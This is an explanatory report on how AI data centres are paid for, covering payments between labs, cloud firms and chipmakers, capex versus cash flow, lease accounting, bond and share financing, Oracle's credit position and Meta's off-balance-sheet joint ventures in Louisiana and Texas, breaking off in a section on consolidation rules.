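# How AI data centres are paid for, and which firms profit from them

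## The firms, the payments between them and the accounts

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train AI models and run them for users. The computers contain accelerators, chips that do AI calculations much faster than ordinary processors. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) are the most common kind. Four of the largest data centre owners, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it for AI (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The companies that make the chips, own the buildings and develop the models are mostly different, so a data centre depends on a series of payments from one company to the next. Alphabet's Google is the main exception because it designs chips, runs data centres and develops its own models.

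### Who pays whom

Money enters the chain from users. Some directly pay an AI lab, a firm such as OpenAI or Anthropic that develops the leading models, through a subscription or a fee for each request their software sends. Others pay a cloud service, which rents out computing over the internet and usually sells AI products as well. Microsoft, for example, sells an office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had more than 30 million paid seats by July 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). Its cloud arm, Azure, sells companies the use of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French lab Mistral alongside Microsoft's own.

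The labs spend much of the money they take in on computing, which most of them rent from hyperscalers or neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest operators of data centres: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. Neoclouds are younger, smaller firms, such as CoreWeave and Nscale, that buy AI chips and rent them out. Hyperscalers also serve many customers besides the labs. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than the developers of frontier models, and Microsoft runs its own products on the same machines.

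Hyperscalers and neoclouds then pay their suppliers. Alphabet says its infrastructure includes tensor processing units (TPUs, its own accelerators), Nvidia GPUs, networking equipment, and data centres that it mostly builds and sometimes leases. About 60% of Alphabet's planned spending for 2026 is for servers and the other 40% is for data centres and networking, according to S&P Global (2026). Nvidia sells most of the accelerators, and AMD is its main rival. Nvidia now earns almost all of its revenue from data centres, which brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Broadcom helps Google and others design their own chips and sells the parts that link servers together. Construction firms put up the buildings, and power companies charge for electricity for as long as the servers run.

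Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design accelerators and pay TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips, to manufacture them. They also need large amounts of fast memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply. When these suppliers raise their prices, costs also rise for the companies building data centres. Microsoft's spending in the spring of 2026 was higher partly because components had become more expensive.

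Some money goes the other way, from seller to buyer. Suppliers buy shares in their customers, and Nvidia alone put $58.1 billion into the shares of AI companies in nine months (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). Suppliers also guarantee customers' rents or debts, so a lender who doubts a young neocloud can rely on the chipmaker's guarantee. A supplier can also pay a customer in advance for computing time, which gives a neocloud cash before its servers earn any.

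### Buying $12 billion of servers

Profit and cash flow can differ greatly when a company buys long-lived equipment, so companies publish a cash flow statement alongside their profit figures. In the United States, according to the accounting firm KPMG's handbook, the statement sorts every movement of cash into operating activities (running the business), investing activities (buying and selling long-lived assets) and financing activities (dealing with lenders and shareholders).

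Four terms carry most of what follows.

- Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, such as buildings and servers.
- Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in from its operations before it buys any such assets.
- Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus the cash the firm paid for capex. The research group Epoch AI notes that the big technology companies use this definition themselves.
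- Depreciation is the part of an asset's cost that a firm charges against its profit each year. The firm spreads the cost over the asset's useful life, the number of years it expects to use it.

Suppose that a firm pays $12 billion in cash for servers on the first day of the year and gives them a useful life of six years, with no value left at the end. Customers pay $4 billion a year to use them, and electricity, staff and other running costs come to $1 billion a year. This example ignores taxes.

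The firm pays the whole $12 billion in year one and records it under investing activities. The purchase does not affect operating cash flow, which is $4 billion minus $1 billion, or $3 billion, in each of the six years. Free cash flow is therefore an outflow of $9 billion in year one ($3 billion minus $12 billion) and an inflow of $3 billion in each later year.

To calculate its profit, the firm subtracts its running costs and depreciation, which is $12 billion divided by six, or $2 billion a year. (Alphabet includes the depreciation of its technical infrastructure in its cost of revenues, according to its *FAQs and General Information*.) That leaves an operating profit of $1 billion every year, including the year with a net cash outflow of $9 billion. No cash moves when the firm records depreciation, because it spent the cash at the start. A cash flow statement therefore usually begins with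 profit and adds depreciation back. Here, $1 billion plus $2 billion gives the $3 billion of operating cash flow.

Over the full six years, free cash flow and profit each add up to $6 billion. Only the timing differs, and that does little harm if a firm buys one batch of servers and stops.

The position is different for a firm that buys more servers each year. Suppose it buys $12 billion of servers in year one, $24 billion in year two and $48 billion in year three, on the first day of each year, and that every server earns and costs the same as before.

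| $ billion | Servers bought | Operating cash flow | Depreciation | Operating profit | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −9 |
| Year 2 | 24 | 9 | 6 | 3 | −15 |
| Year 3 | 48 | 21 | 14 | 7 | −27 |

Profit rises sevenfold while the firm spends $51 billion more than it collects, a gap it has to cover from savings, lenders or shareholders. The firm has done nothing improper. The servers earn more than they cost, so long as they last six years and customers keep paying. If the firm stopped buying after year three, it would collect $21 billion of cash in year four. But it would still record $14 billion of depreciation whatever customers did, and a fall of a quarter in what they paid would reduce the profit to zero. The six-year life is also the firm's own estimate, and how long AI chips stay useful is in dispute.

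Amazon's 2026 results look much like the table. For the quarter to September, Amazon (2026) reported operating income (operating profit) of $28.1 billion and a record operating margin of 13.9% of sales. *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the cash figures for the twelve months to September. Operating cash flow grew 29% to $168.3 billion. Purchases of property and equipment grew by $94.8 billion to about $210.7 billion, an increase Amazon attributed mainly to AI. Free cash flow went from an inflow of $14.8 billion a year earlier to an outflow of $42.4 billion. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that Amazon's shares fell 7% after the announcement, with investors worried about the cash, although the results had also fallen short of analysts' forecasts.

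Profit differs from cash because of share gains as well as depreciation. Net income, the figure at the bottom of the profit statement, includes gains on shares a firm owns, even if it hasn't sold them and so has received no cash. In the quarter to June 2026, Amazon reported net income of $62.6 billion, which included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. Its free cash flow over the twelve months to June was negative $7.6 billion. Operating income excludes gains on shares, so it is a better guide to how the data centres are doing.

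### Leasing the same servers

A firm can also lease servers or a whole data centre, paying the owner for a set number of years. US accounting rules divide leases into two types. A finance lease is so close to a purchase that the firm records it as one, with an asset and a debt. An operating lease is an ordinary lease, and the firm records the payments as a rent expense over the term.

A lease that meets none of the tests in the accounting rules is an operating lease, as Deloitte's *Differences Between ASC 842 and Previous Guidance Under ASC 840* explains. The two tests that matter most for data centres are whether the lease runs for the major part of the asset's remaining life, and whether the present value of the payments is substantially all of what the asset is worth. Firms may still apply these tests using the older thresholds of 75% of the life and 90% of the value.

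Finance leases and operating leases both go on the balance sheet, the list of what a firm owns and owes. A signed lease appears only in the notes to the accounts until the day it begins. On that day the firm records an asset (the right to use the servers) and a liability (the payments it owes), and no cash moves, as Deloitte's *14.2 Lessee* sets out. With an operating lease, the whole of each payment normally lowers operating cash flow. With a finance lease, only the interest part does, and the part that repays the debt counts as financing.

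Under a finance lease, the firm in the earlier example has the $12 billion of servers for all six years of their life and pays $2.5 billion at the end of each year. The payments total $15 billion, which implies interest of about 6.8% a year. About $0.8 billion of the first payment is interest and $1.7 billion repays debt. Under an operating lease, the firm takes the same servers for only three years. This example keeps the yearly payment at $2.5 billion for comparison, though a real owner would probably charge more for the shorter term. The lease covers half of the servers' life, and its payments are worth about $6.6 billion today, little more than half the price, so it falls well below both thresholds.

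| Year one, $ billion | Purchase for cash | Finance lease, six years | Operating lease, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, if the firm counts finance leases | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Capex, cash only | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating cash flow | 3 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Free cash flow | −9 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Operating profit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Profit after interest | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual change in cash | −9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

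The same machines can thus add $12 billion to a firm's reported capex or nothing. Free cash flow is also a poor guide, because it excludes repayments of the lease debt. Both leases take $2.5 billion in cash in year one, but free cash flow is $1.7 billion higher under the finance lease. A finance lease reduces profit more than an operating lease does in its early years, when the debt and the interest on it are largest. In Deloitte's example of a three-year lease with payments totalling $45,000, the first-year expense is about $15,700 as a finance lease and $15,000 as an operating lease.

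Microsoft's accounts for April to June 2026 illustrate this. Its capex was $41 billion, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, and it paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment. (The finance leases and cash payments add up to slightly more than $41 billion, presumably because a firm does not pay for everything in the quarter in which it arrives.) Operating cash flow was $55.4 billion, and subtracting the cash payments gives the $19.6 billion of free cash flow that Microsoft reported. Subtracting total capex instead would give $14.4 billion. Microsoft also said that larger payments on operating leases had held back the growth of its operating cash flow, as the last column of the table suggests they would.

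In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the useful life it assumes for its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease on a building with a 15-year life covers the whole of that life, so it is a finance lease. If the building's life is 25 years, the same lease covers only 60% of it, which is below the usual threshold for a finance lease, and it can be classed as an operating lease. Microsoft therefore expected more of its future data centre leases to be operating leases, which its capex figure excludes. It lowered its capex forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion, from the $190 billion reported in The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026), though its investment plans had not changed. In October it cut the forecast again, to $170 billion, this time because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, as Fitzgerald noted.

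With a long operating lease, a hyperscaler replaces a large payment at the start with many years of operating expense, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. The hyperscaler still has an obligation to pay, which the paper describes as economically close to debt.

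## Cash flow, bonds and new shares

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects between July and September 2026, up 84% from the same months of 2025, by Fitzgerald's calculation. Until recently the four firms paid for nearly all such spending with cash from their businesses. In the third quarter of 2026 three of them spent more than they collected, and the group now relies heavily on lenders. Alphabet has also sold new shares, which the big technology firms had long avoided.

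### What each firm is spending

| $ billion | Capex, July–September 2026 | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 45 | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 210 | over 640 | 720–740 |

These figures come from Fitzgerald, except Microsoft's quarterly number, which is the total minus the other three. The firms don't all count the same things. Amazon's $78.7 billion includes finance leases, while 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, put its capex for the quarter at $75.9 billion. Amazon's $220 billion forecast covers only cash spending, whereas Meta's includes finance lease repayments, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

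The forecasts rose by at least $80 billion between January and October. Part of that increase only covers higher component prices. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, expected spending on processors and servers to roughly double to $380 billion in 2026 and attributed some of the rise to a shortage of fast memory.

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will probably spend a trillion dollars together that year. That is well above what analysts expected in July, when the estimates FactSet collected for the four plus Oracle did not pass $900 billion until fiscal 2028. Analysts have repeatedly had to raise these estimates.

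Asked about the cost, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors "We can fund this plan." He expects Amazon Web Services (AWS), the firm's cloud business, to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. AWS now has sales of $184 billion a year, so two years of 40% growth would take it to about $360 billion. In the third quarter AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion, a margin of 39%. If that margin held, the extra sales would add nearly $70 billion a year to operating profit. Amazon would have spent well over $400 billion by then, though some of that money pays for warehouses and other things besides AWS.

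### When capex overtakes cash flow

In June 2026 Epoch AI projected when capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow. It took operating cash flow and cash paid for property and equipment from the firms' quarterly and annual reports to the US securities regulator, and left out new finance leases.

Epoch AI then fitted an exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage every year, to each of the two totals. The data cover the twelve quarters from the second quarter of 2023, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. The fitted curves grow by about 70% a year for capex and about 23% for operating cash flow.

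At those rates, capex as a share of operating cash flow rises by a factor of 1.70 ÷ 1.23, or about 1.38, every year. On the fitted lines, capex equals operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It is about 85% of operating cash flow half a year before that point and would be 138% a year after it, when the firms would have to fund more than a quarter of their capex from other sources.

The date of the crossing depends on the method. Starting the cash flow fit earlier, at any point from the beginning of 2022, moves the crossing to between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Adjusting for the seasons delays it by about a quarter, because Amazon collects so much of its cash around Christmas. Epoch AI describes the result as an extension of past trends, not a forecast. It doesn't model how the new data centres will affect operating cash flow, though firms are building them to increase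 that cash flow later.

The combined date has held up. Fitzgerald's total of the four largest firms' free cash flow over the latest twelve months fell from $150.6 billion in June 2026 to $62.4 billion in September. Each new quarter in this total replaces the same quarter of the previous year, so free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was $88 billion lower than in the third quarter of 2025. In the year to September 2025 the four firms had free cash flow of $209 billion, an average of $52 billion a quarter. If the third quarter of 2025 was average, the four spent about $36 billion more than they collected in the third quarter of 2026. Including Oracle, whose capex already exceeded its operating cash flow on Epoch AI's trends, would make the shortfall larger.

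The predicted dates for individual firms were less accurate. On Epoch AI's trends, Amazon would cross around the middle of 2026, Alphabet in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. Amazon crossed roughly on time. But Alphabet had negative free cash flow in both the second and third quarters of 2026, and Meta's was negative in the third. Only Microsoft still had cash left over. One bad quarter doesn't refute a trend line, since actual quarters fall on either side of it. Whether the trends were wrong for Alphabet and Meta depends on whether their shortfalls are temporary or they have started to spend more than they earn.

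### Alphabet's fine and Meta's settlements

Alphabet's free cash flow was negative that quarter, for both unusual and lasting reasons. Operating income rose 30% to $40.6 billion, but operating cash flow fell 13% to $42.3 billion. Purchases of property and equipment more than doubled to $51.4 billion, or 121% of operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

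Profit and operating cash flow diverged mainly because of working capital, the money a firm has tied up in unsold stock and customers' unpaid bills, less what it owes to others. Working capital and similar items reduced cash by $17.4 billion in the quarter, whereas they had added $3.8 billion a year earlier. Alphabet said that capex, paying a European Commission fine and building up a stock of TPU systems to sell to other companies had all put pressure on its free cash flow.

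Alphabet put $3.2 billion into inventory in the quarter, which explains about a third of the $9.1 billion shortfall. Without that spending, free cash flow would still have been negative by $5.8 billion, so the fine would have had to be at least that large for Alphabet to have broken even without both the inventory spending and the fine.

In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's operating cash flow was $127.1 billion and its capex was $132.0 billion, a shortfall of $4.8 billion. The cash flow figure is after $11.0 billion put into inventory. Without the TPU stock, Alphabet would have had about $6 billion left over.

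The fine is a one-off, but the build-up of TPU inventory may not be. Alphabet gets the cash back when it sells the systems, but a growing hardware business needs more inventory each year, so the build-up could continue to use cash for as long as TPU sales grow.

Alphabet's spending plans make the question less important, because at the current growth rate of its operating cash flow it would run a deficit even without a fine. To reach its forecast for 2026, it has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months of the year. Rijo's figures imply that its operating cash flow in the same months of 2025 was about $52 billion. Alphabet would have to increase that cash flow by 20% to 39% to avoid a third quarterly deficit, but the increase over the first nine months of 2026 was 13%.

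Meta's shortfall was much smaller, at $2.1 billion. Meta (2026) reported that revenue grew 26% to $64.6 billion while costs grew 68%, and operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion. Gerut (2026) attributed part of the fall to legal settlements that cost billions of dollars. Paying those settlements could account for the entire shortfall, although firms often record a settlement in one quarter and pay it in another. Meta also subtracts finance lease repayments when it calculates free cash flow, and Epoch AI doesn't, so Meta's free cash flow would be a little higher on Epoch AI's measure.

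The third quarter alone is therefore weak evidence that Meta has crossed a year early, but its plans for the fourth quarter are stronger evidence. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, so its forecast requires another $49 billion to $59 billion by December, compared with operating cash flow of about $33 billion in the third quarter. Advertising brings in more money before Christmas, but it would have to bring in far more to close that gap.

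### Savings and bonds

A firm that spends more than it collects can first use its own money. The four largest firms all have large cash reserves and can also stop paying cash to shareholders. Alphabet bought back no shares in the third quarter of 2026, though it had bought some back a year earlier.

After that, firms usually sell bonds. A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The firm pays interest, normally at a fixed rate, and repays the principal on a set date. In fiscal 2024 the increase in the five firms' debt equalled 9% of their capex, according to FactSet. In the twelve months to mid-2026 it equalled 32%. Capex was $490 billion over roughly the same twelve months, so the firms added about $157 billion of debt, bringing their total to about $700 billion.

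Investors have been willing to lend. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes (bonds, usually with shorter terms) in the third quarter, three times its shortfall. Amazon sold a $25 billion bond in the summer and received orders for 2.5 times that amount, down from 3.2 times for its bond in March.

The firms also borrow outside the United States. Big technology companies now sell enough bonds in euros that the European Central Bank discussed them separately in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026). In February 2026 Alphabet sold £1 billion of sterling bonds that it need not repay for 100 years. Such bonds suit pension funds and insurers, which have promised to make payments far into the future. For Alphabet the bond is close to a permanent loan. At an interest rate of 6%, repaying £1 billion in a century is equivalent to paying only about £3 million today, so nearly all of the cost is interest.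 The bond will also outlast the assets it helps to buy. Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centres seven to 40 years.

A firm's borrowing cost depends partly on its credit rating. Agencies such as S&P and Moody's grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay, and bonds rated BBB− or better on S&P's scale (Baa3 on Moody's) count as investment grade. A bond's spread is how much more it yields than a government bond of similar length, which is the extra return investors want for taking the risk. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability, said that spreads on US corporate bonds were still below their long-run median. Spreads on investment-grade bonds had changed little since the previous report, despite the large amount of new debt for sale. But government yields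 had risen, so borrowing had become more expensive.

Rating agencies often compare a firm's debt with its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). FactSet puts total debt at around one year's EBITDA or less for every hyperscaler except Oracle. Debt minus cash at those four firms is well below the 1.0 to 1.5 times EBITDA at which firms with their ratings would typically face a downgrade.

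This ratio makes firms that buy a lot of chips look stronger than they are. EBITDA leaves out depreciation, but firms have to replace their servers when they wear out or become outdated. Computing equipment will make up about 60% of the hyperscalers' capex in 2026, up from 43% in 2022, so they will have to repeat a larger share of their spending in a few years.

### Why Alphabet sold shares

In June 2026 Alphabet announced it would raise $80 billion by selling new shares, and a day later it increased the amount to $84.75 billion. FactSet calls this the largest share sale ever by a company already on the stock market, though it consisted of two sales with different purposes.

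Alphabet raised $44.75 billion for general corporate purposes such as capital spending on AI, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. It also has a separate $40 billion at-the-market programme, in which a firm gradually sells new shares on the stock exchange at the current price. Alphabet will use that money mainly for taxes on its employees' pay. Employees owe tax on shares they receive as pay, and the employer has to pass that tax to the government in cash. The programme helps to pay for AI indirectly, by leaving more of Alphabet's other cash for data centres. In the third quarter Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares.

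Most highly rated companies prefer to borrow, because interest is tax-deductible and existing shareholders keep their whole share of the business. Suppose a firm worth $4 trillion earns $160 billion a year after tax and needs $40 billion. It could sell bonds that pay 5% interest, which would cost $2 billion a year, or about $1.6 billion after the tax saving at the US rate of 21%. Or it could sell $40 billion of new shares. The new shareholders would then own about 1% of the firm, and their share of its profit would also be about $1.6 billion a year.

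| Yearly cost to existing shareholders, $ billion | Bonds | New shares |
|---|---|---|
| Profit halves to 80 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Profit stays at 160 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Profit doubles to 320 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The table leaves out whatever the firm earns by investing the $40 billion, which is the same in both cases. The cost of the bonds is fixed, and the firm eventually has to repay the $40 billion. The new shareholders take 1% of whatever profit the firm makes, but the firm never has to repay them. Existing shareholders are therefore better off with new shares if AI disappoints and with bonds if it succeeds. The share price also matters, because if this firm were worth only $2 trillion, it would have to give up about 2% of its profit to raise the same money.

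That helps to explain why Alphabet was the first of the four to do it. Of the five hyperscalers, only Alphabet's shares beat the S&P 500 index of large US companies in the year to July 2026. New shares also protect its credit rating, since they add nothing to its debt. FactSet suggests that timing was another reason. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public for the first time, and investors can put only so much money into AI, so a firm that sells before them doesn't have to compete with them for it.

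### Oracle

Oracle had much less financial room than the other four when it began to build. In its fiscal year to May 2026, its capex was 174% of its operating cash flow. It raised $43 billion from debt and $5 billion from new shares that year.

Oracle can't easily slow down, because it has signed contracts to build capacity for OpenAI. On 9 July 2026 S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, citing the surge in capex, negative free cash flow and Oracle's dependence on a few customers. Moody's still rated Oracle one step higher but with a negative outlook, meaning it might cut the rating. Another downgrade by S&P would make Oracle's bonds speculative, or "junk". Many funds' own rules bar them from buying such bonds, so a firm that loses its investment-grade status usually finds fewer lenders and pays more interest.

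Investors can insure against a default with a credit default swap, paying a yearly fee to a seller who makes up the loss if the borrower fails to pay. The fee on a five-year contract for Oracle's debt reached about 1.3% in early December 2025, its highest since 2009. An investor would have paid about $130,000 a year to insure $10 million of Oracle bonds.

That price gives a rough idea of how likely investors thought a default was. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in an Oracle default, which is the usual assumption, a seller who charges 1.3% breaks even when the chance of default is about 2.2% a year (1.3 ÷ 0.6). Sellers also want to be paid for taking the risk, so they probably thought the chance was lower than that. The price predates S&P's downgrade, and FactSet expected a matching cut by Moody's to raise the cost of insurance and lower the price of the bonds.

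Oracle plans to raise about $40 billion in the fiscal year to May 2027, around half from debt and the rest from shares. Shares made up only about a tenth of the money it raised the year before. Unlike Alphabet, which had a comfortable credit rating when it sold shares, Oracle is selling them when it is one step from losing investment grade and investors already consider it risky.

### The Federal Reserve's figures

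The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave data centre debt its own section in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, which none of the previous five editions had done. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported the main figures:

- Borrowers issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, about five times the $130 billion they issued in the whole of 2023.
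- This debt made up about 31% of all the investment-grade debt that non-financial companies issued in 2026. In 2023 its share was below 6%.
- Borrowers owe more than $1.1 trillion of such debt in public markets. Private lenders have made large loans as well, and the Fed can't measure the total precisely.
- The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies involved.

The Fed's $680 billion is much more than the roughly $157 billion that the five hyperscalers added to their debts in the year to mid-2026. The Fed also counts other borrowers, including those behind individual data centre projects, and it counts all new debt, even debt used to repay old loans.

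The Federal Reserve's figure of nearly $1 trillion for banks' AI exposure covers large technology firms, data centre developers, special-purpose entities (companies set up to own and finance particular projects), private lending funds and electricity utilities (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure*, 2026). Amazon could repay its banks from its shops and ordinary cloud services even if AI failed completely, and a utility has other customers. The figure therefore measures how much business banks do with these companies, and the banks' likely losses would be far smaller. The Fed described the banking system as sound.

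High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold much of the riskiest debt, Lichtenberg noted, and banks are not its main holders. Fed governor Michael Barr worried that losses could spread because "it is hard to know where risk resides". The Fed counted more than $3 trillion of future leases, contracts and guarantees at seven technology companies, most of which their balance sheets do not show as debt.

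Financial professionals have become more nervous about AI. In September and October the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 contacts at banks, funds and other firms about threats to the financial system, and 87% named AI, up from 50% of 20 contacts in the spring. Both samples are tiny, but a rise from 10 people to 20 is large enough to matter. Those who named AI cited doubts about the return on AI capital spending and the risk of a fall in AI shares.

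### How much more the firms could borrow

In August, John Williams, president of the New York Fed, was "not as worried" about the leverage for now because the borrowers have high earnings, according to the Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). The article also cited Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who calculated that the data centre boom was less than half the size of the US housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP.

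The telecoms boom of the 1990s is a closer comparison, since firms then also spent heavily on networks before they had the customers to fill them. According to 樊, the Fed thinks investment in data centres may soon grow faster than telecoms investment did then. The Fed also noted that the hyperscalers' strong cash flow gave them less need to borrow than the telecoms firms had, at least until this year. Overall US business debt has continued to shrink slowly relative to GDP, though it is still high by historical standards.

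The four largest firms can probably afford 2027. Their combined free cash flow for 2026 looks likely to end up near zero, so their operating cash flow should be somewhere around the $730 billion they are spending. Suppose capex reaches $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects. If operating cash flow grows by 23%, Epoch AI's trend rate, it reaches about $900 billion and leaves a gap of $100 billion. If it grows by only 13%, as Alphabet's did in the first nine months of 2026, the gap is about $175 billion. The hyperscalers borrowed roughly that much in the year to mid-2026 without much trouble. (Dividends and share buybacks would add to the bill, but firms can cut buybacks quickly.)

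If capex instead kept growing at 70% a year, it would reach $1.24 trillion in 2027. Even with cash flow growing at 23% a year, the gap would be about $340 billion that year and about $1 trillion in 2028. No group of companies could borrow on that scale for long, so either capex growth will have to slow or AI revenue will have to grow much faster than the firms' cash flow has so far.

The usual answer to worries about the strong firms' debt is that they could slow their spending, but they have already promised some of the money. A hyperscaler that stopped buying servers would soon have a lot of spare cash, as the example of the $12 billion server purchases suggests. But at the end of September Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, such as equipment and energy, more than four times its capex for 2026. The commitments run over several years, and Alphabet may be able to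 renegotiate some of them, but it could not quickly return to its old level of spending. A fall in demand for AI would also probably hit its suppliers and rivals at the same time.

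## Leases and joint ventures that keep data centres off the balance sheet

A hyperscaler that doesn't want to borrow for a new data centre can rent one from a company that borrows instead. Most such deals are plain leases with a developer. In a newer arrangement, the hyperscaler and an investment firm set up a joint venture, a separate company that builds one campus, owns it and leases it to the hyperscaler. The investment firm brings in most of the money, nearly all of it borrowed, and the hyperscaler makes enough commitments to reassure the lenders. Meta has signed two of these deals, in Louisiana and Texas, and has published many of the terms.

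### Hyperion, step by step

Meta is building the Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. It will start with 2 gigawatts of AI computing and could eventually pass 5, according to Bisnow, a property news site. The joint venture covers about $27 billion of the cost, for the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Servers are not included, so Meta's spending on chips for Hyperion should still appear in its capital spending. The campus may also grow beyond what the venture covers, since Meta has announced another $40 billion for it, as Peers reported in *Meta's Louisiana Purchase*.

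Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm, own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Each side has to pay its share of the cost, about $21.6 billion for Blue Owl's funds and $5.4 billion for Meta. When the deal began in October 2025, Meta contributed the land and the unfinished buildings, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion (Meta, 2025). If the $7 billion bought 80%, Meta's 20% was worth $1.75 billion, so the land and building work it contributed must have been valued at about $4.75 billion before the $3 billion payment.

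Blue Owl's funds borrowed most of their share. According to the investment notes on invest24, Morgan Stanley arranged more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity, so lenders supplied over 90% of the outside money. The debt is larger than Blue Owl's $21.6 billion share of the building cost, presumably because it also has to cover interest in the years before Meta pays any rent. The bond fund manager PIMCO was one of the main lenders. The investment firm BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, which were issued by a vehicle called Beignet, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025).

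Meta's leases begin in 2029 and last four years, and Meta can renew them for up to 20 years in total. The first four years of rent come to $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. Bisnow noted that leases to hyperscalers typically run for at least ten years. A four-year lease is a poor basis for a loan of this size, because the rent would repay less than half of the debt even if all of it went to principal.

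Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the campus is worth less than an agreed threshold. The threshold starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time, and the guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. For example, if Meta left a building when its threshold was $5 billion and its value was $3 billion, Meta would owe the venture $2 billion, provided certain other conditions were met.

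Meta's accounts include little of this, according to its filing for the first quarter of 2026. The dates after 2026 in the table are based on the lease terms.

| Stage | What happens | What Meta records |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | Meta owns the land and unfinished buildings | Property, which it paid for through capex |
| October 2025 | Meta contributes them to the venture and receives $3 billion | A 20% investment, worth $1.83 billion at the end of 2025, in place of the property |
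| Construction, to 2029 | Meta pays its 20% of the costs | A growing investment ($2.37 billion by March 2026), with the leases and guarantee in the notes |
| 2029 | Meta moves in and starts paying rent | An asset and a liability for four years of rent, about $10.7 billion at 6% interest |
| 2033, if Meta renews | Meta keeps paying rent | A new asset and liability for the next term |
| 2033, if Meta leaves | Meta pays any shortfall under the guarantee | A loss, as soon as a payment becomes probable |

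Meta (2026) records its 20% stake in the joint venture as an investment in a private company, separately from its property and equipment, so neither that stake nor the other 80% counts towards its capex. Fitzgerald, writing about the third quarter, did not know whether the 20% would be included. Such accounting is one of several reasons why capex totals miss some AI investment.

### The Texas project

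In July 2026 Meta announced a similar venture with BlackRock for a 1-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026). The debt sale came to $12.5 billion, slightly more than the $12 billion Stanciuc (2026) had reported a week earlier.

| | Hyperion, Louisiana | El Paso, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Building cost | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| Owner of the other 80% | Blue Owl funds | BlackRock funds |
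| Partner's first cash payment | $7 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Cash paid to Meta at the start | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Debt raised | over $27 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Leases begin | 2029 | expected from 2028 |
| Lease terms | four years, renewable to 20 | four years, renewable to 20 |
| Guarantee threshold at the start | about $28 billion | about $13 billion |

El Paso's guarantee is a little smaller relative to the cost, at 93% against 104%, but in both deals the threshold starts just above the debt. That suggests the partners sized the guarantee to protect the lenders, leaving the thin layer of equity to take the first losses. The threshold probably falls as the venture's investors repay their loans, though Meta has not published the schedule.

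### Who controls the venture

How Meta accounts for the venture depends first on whether Meta controls it. If it did, Meta would have to consolidate the venture, which means including everything the venture owns and owes in its own accounts. The full $27 billion campus would then appear on Meta's balance sheet.

A firm that owns 20% of a joint venture may still have to consolidate it. US accounting rules have a special test for "variable interest entities", which are companies that depend on support from parties other than their shareholders. A firm consolidates such a company if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the company's economic performance and stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant.

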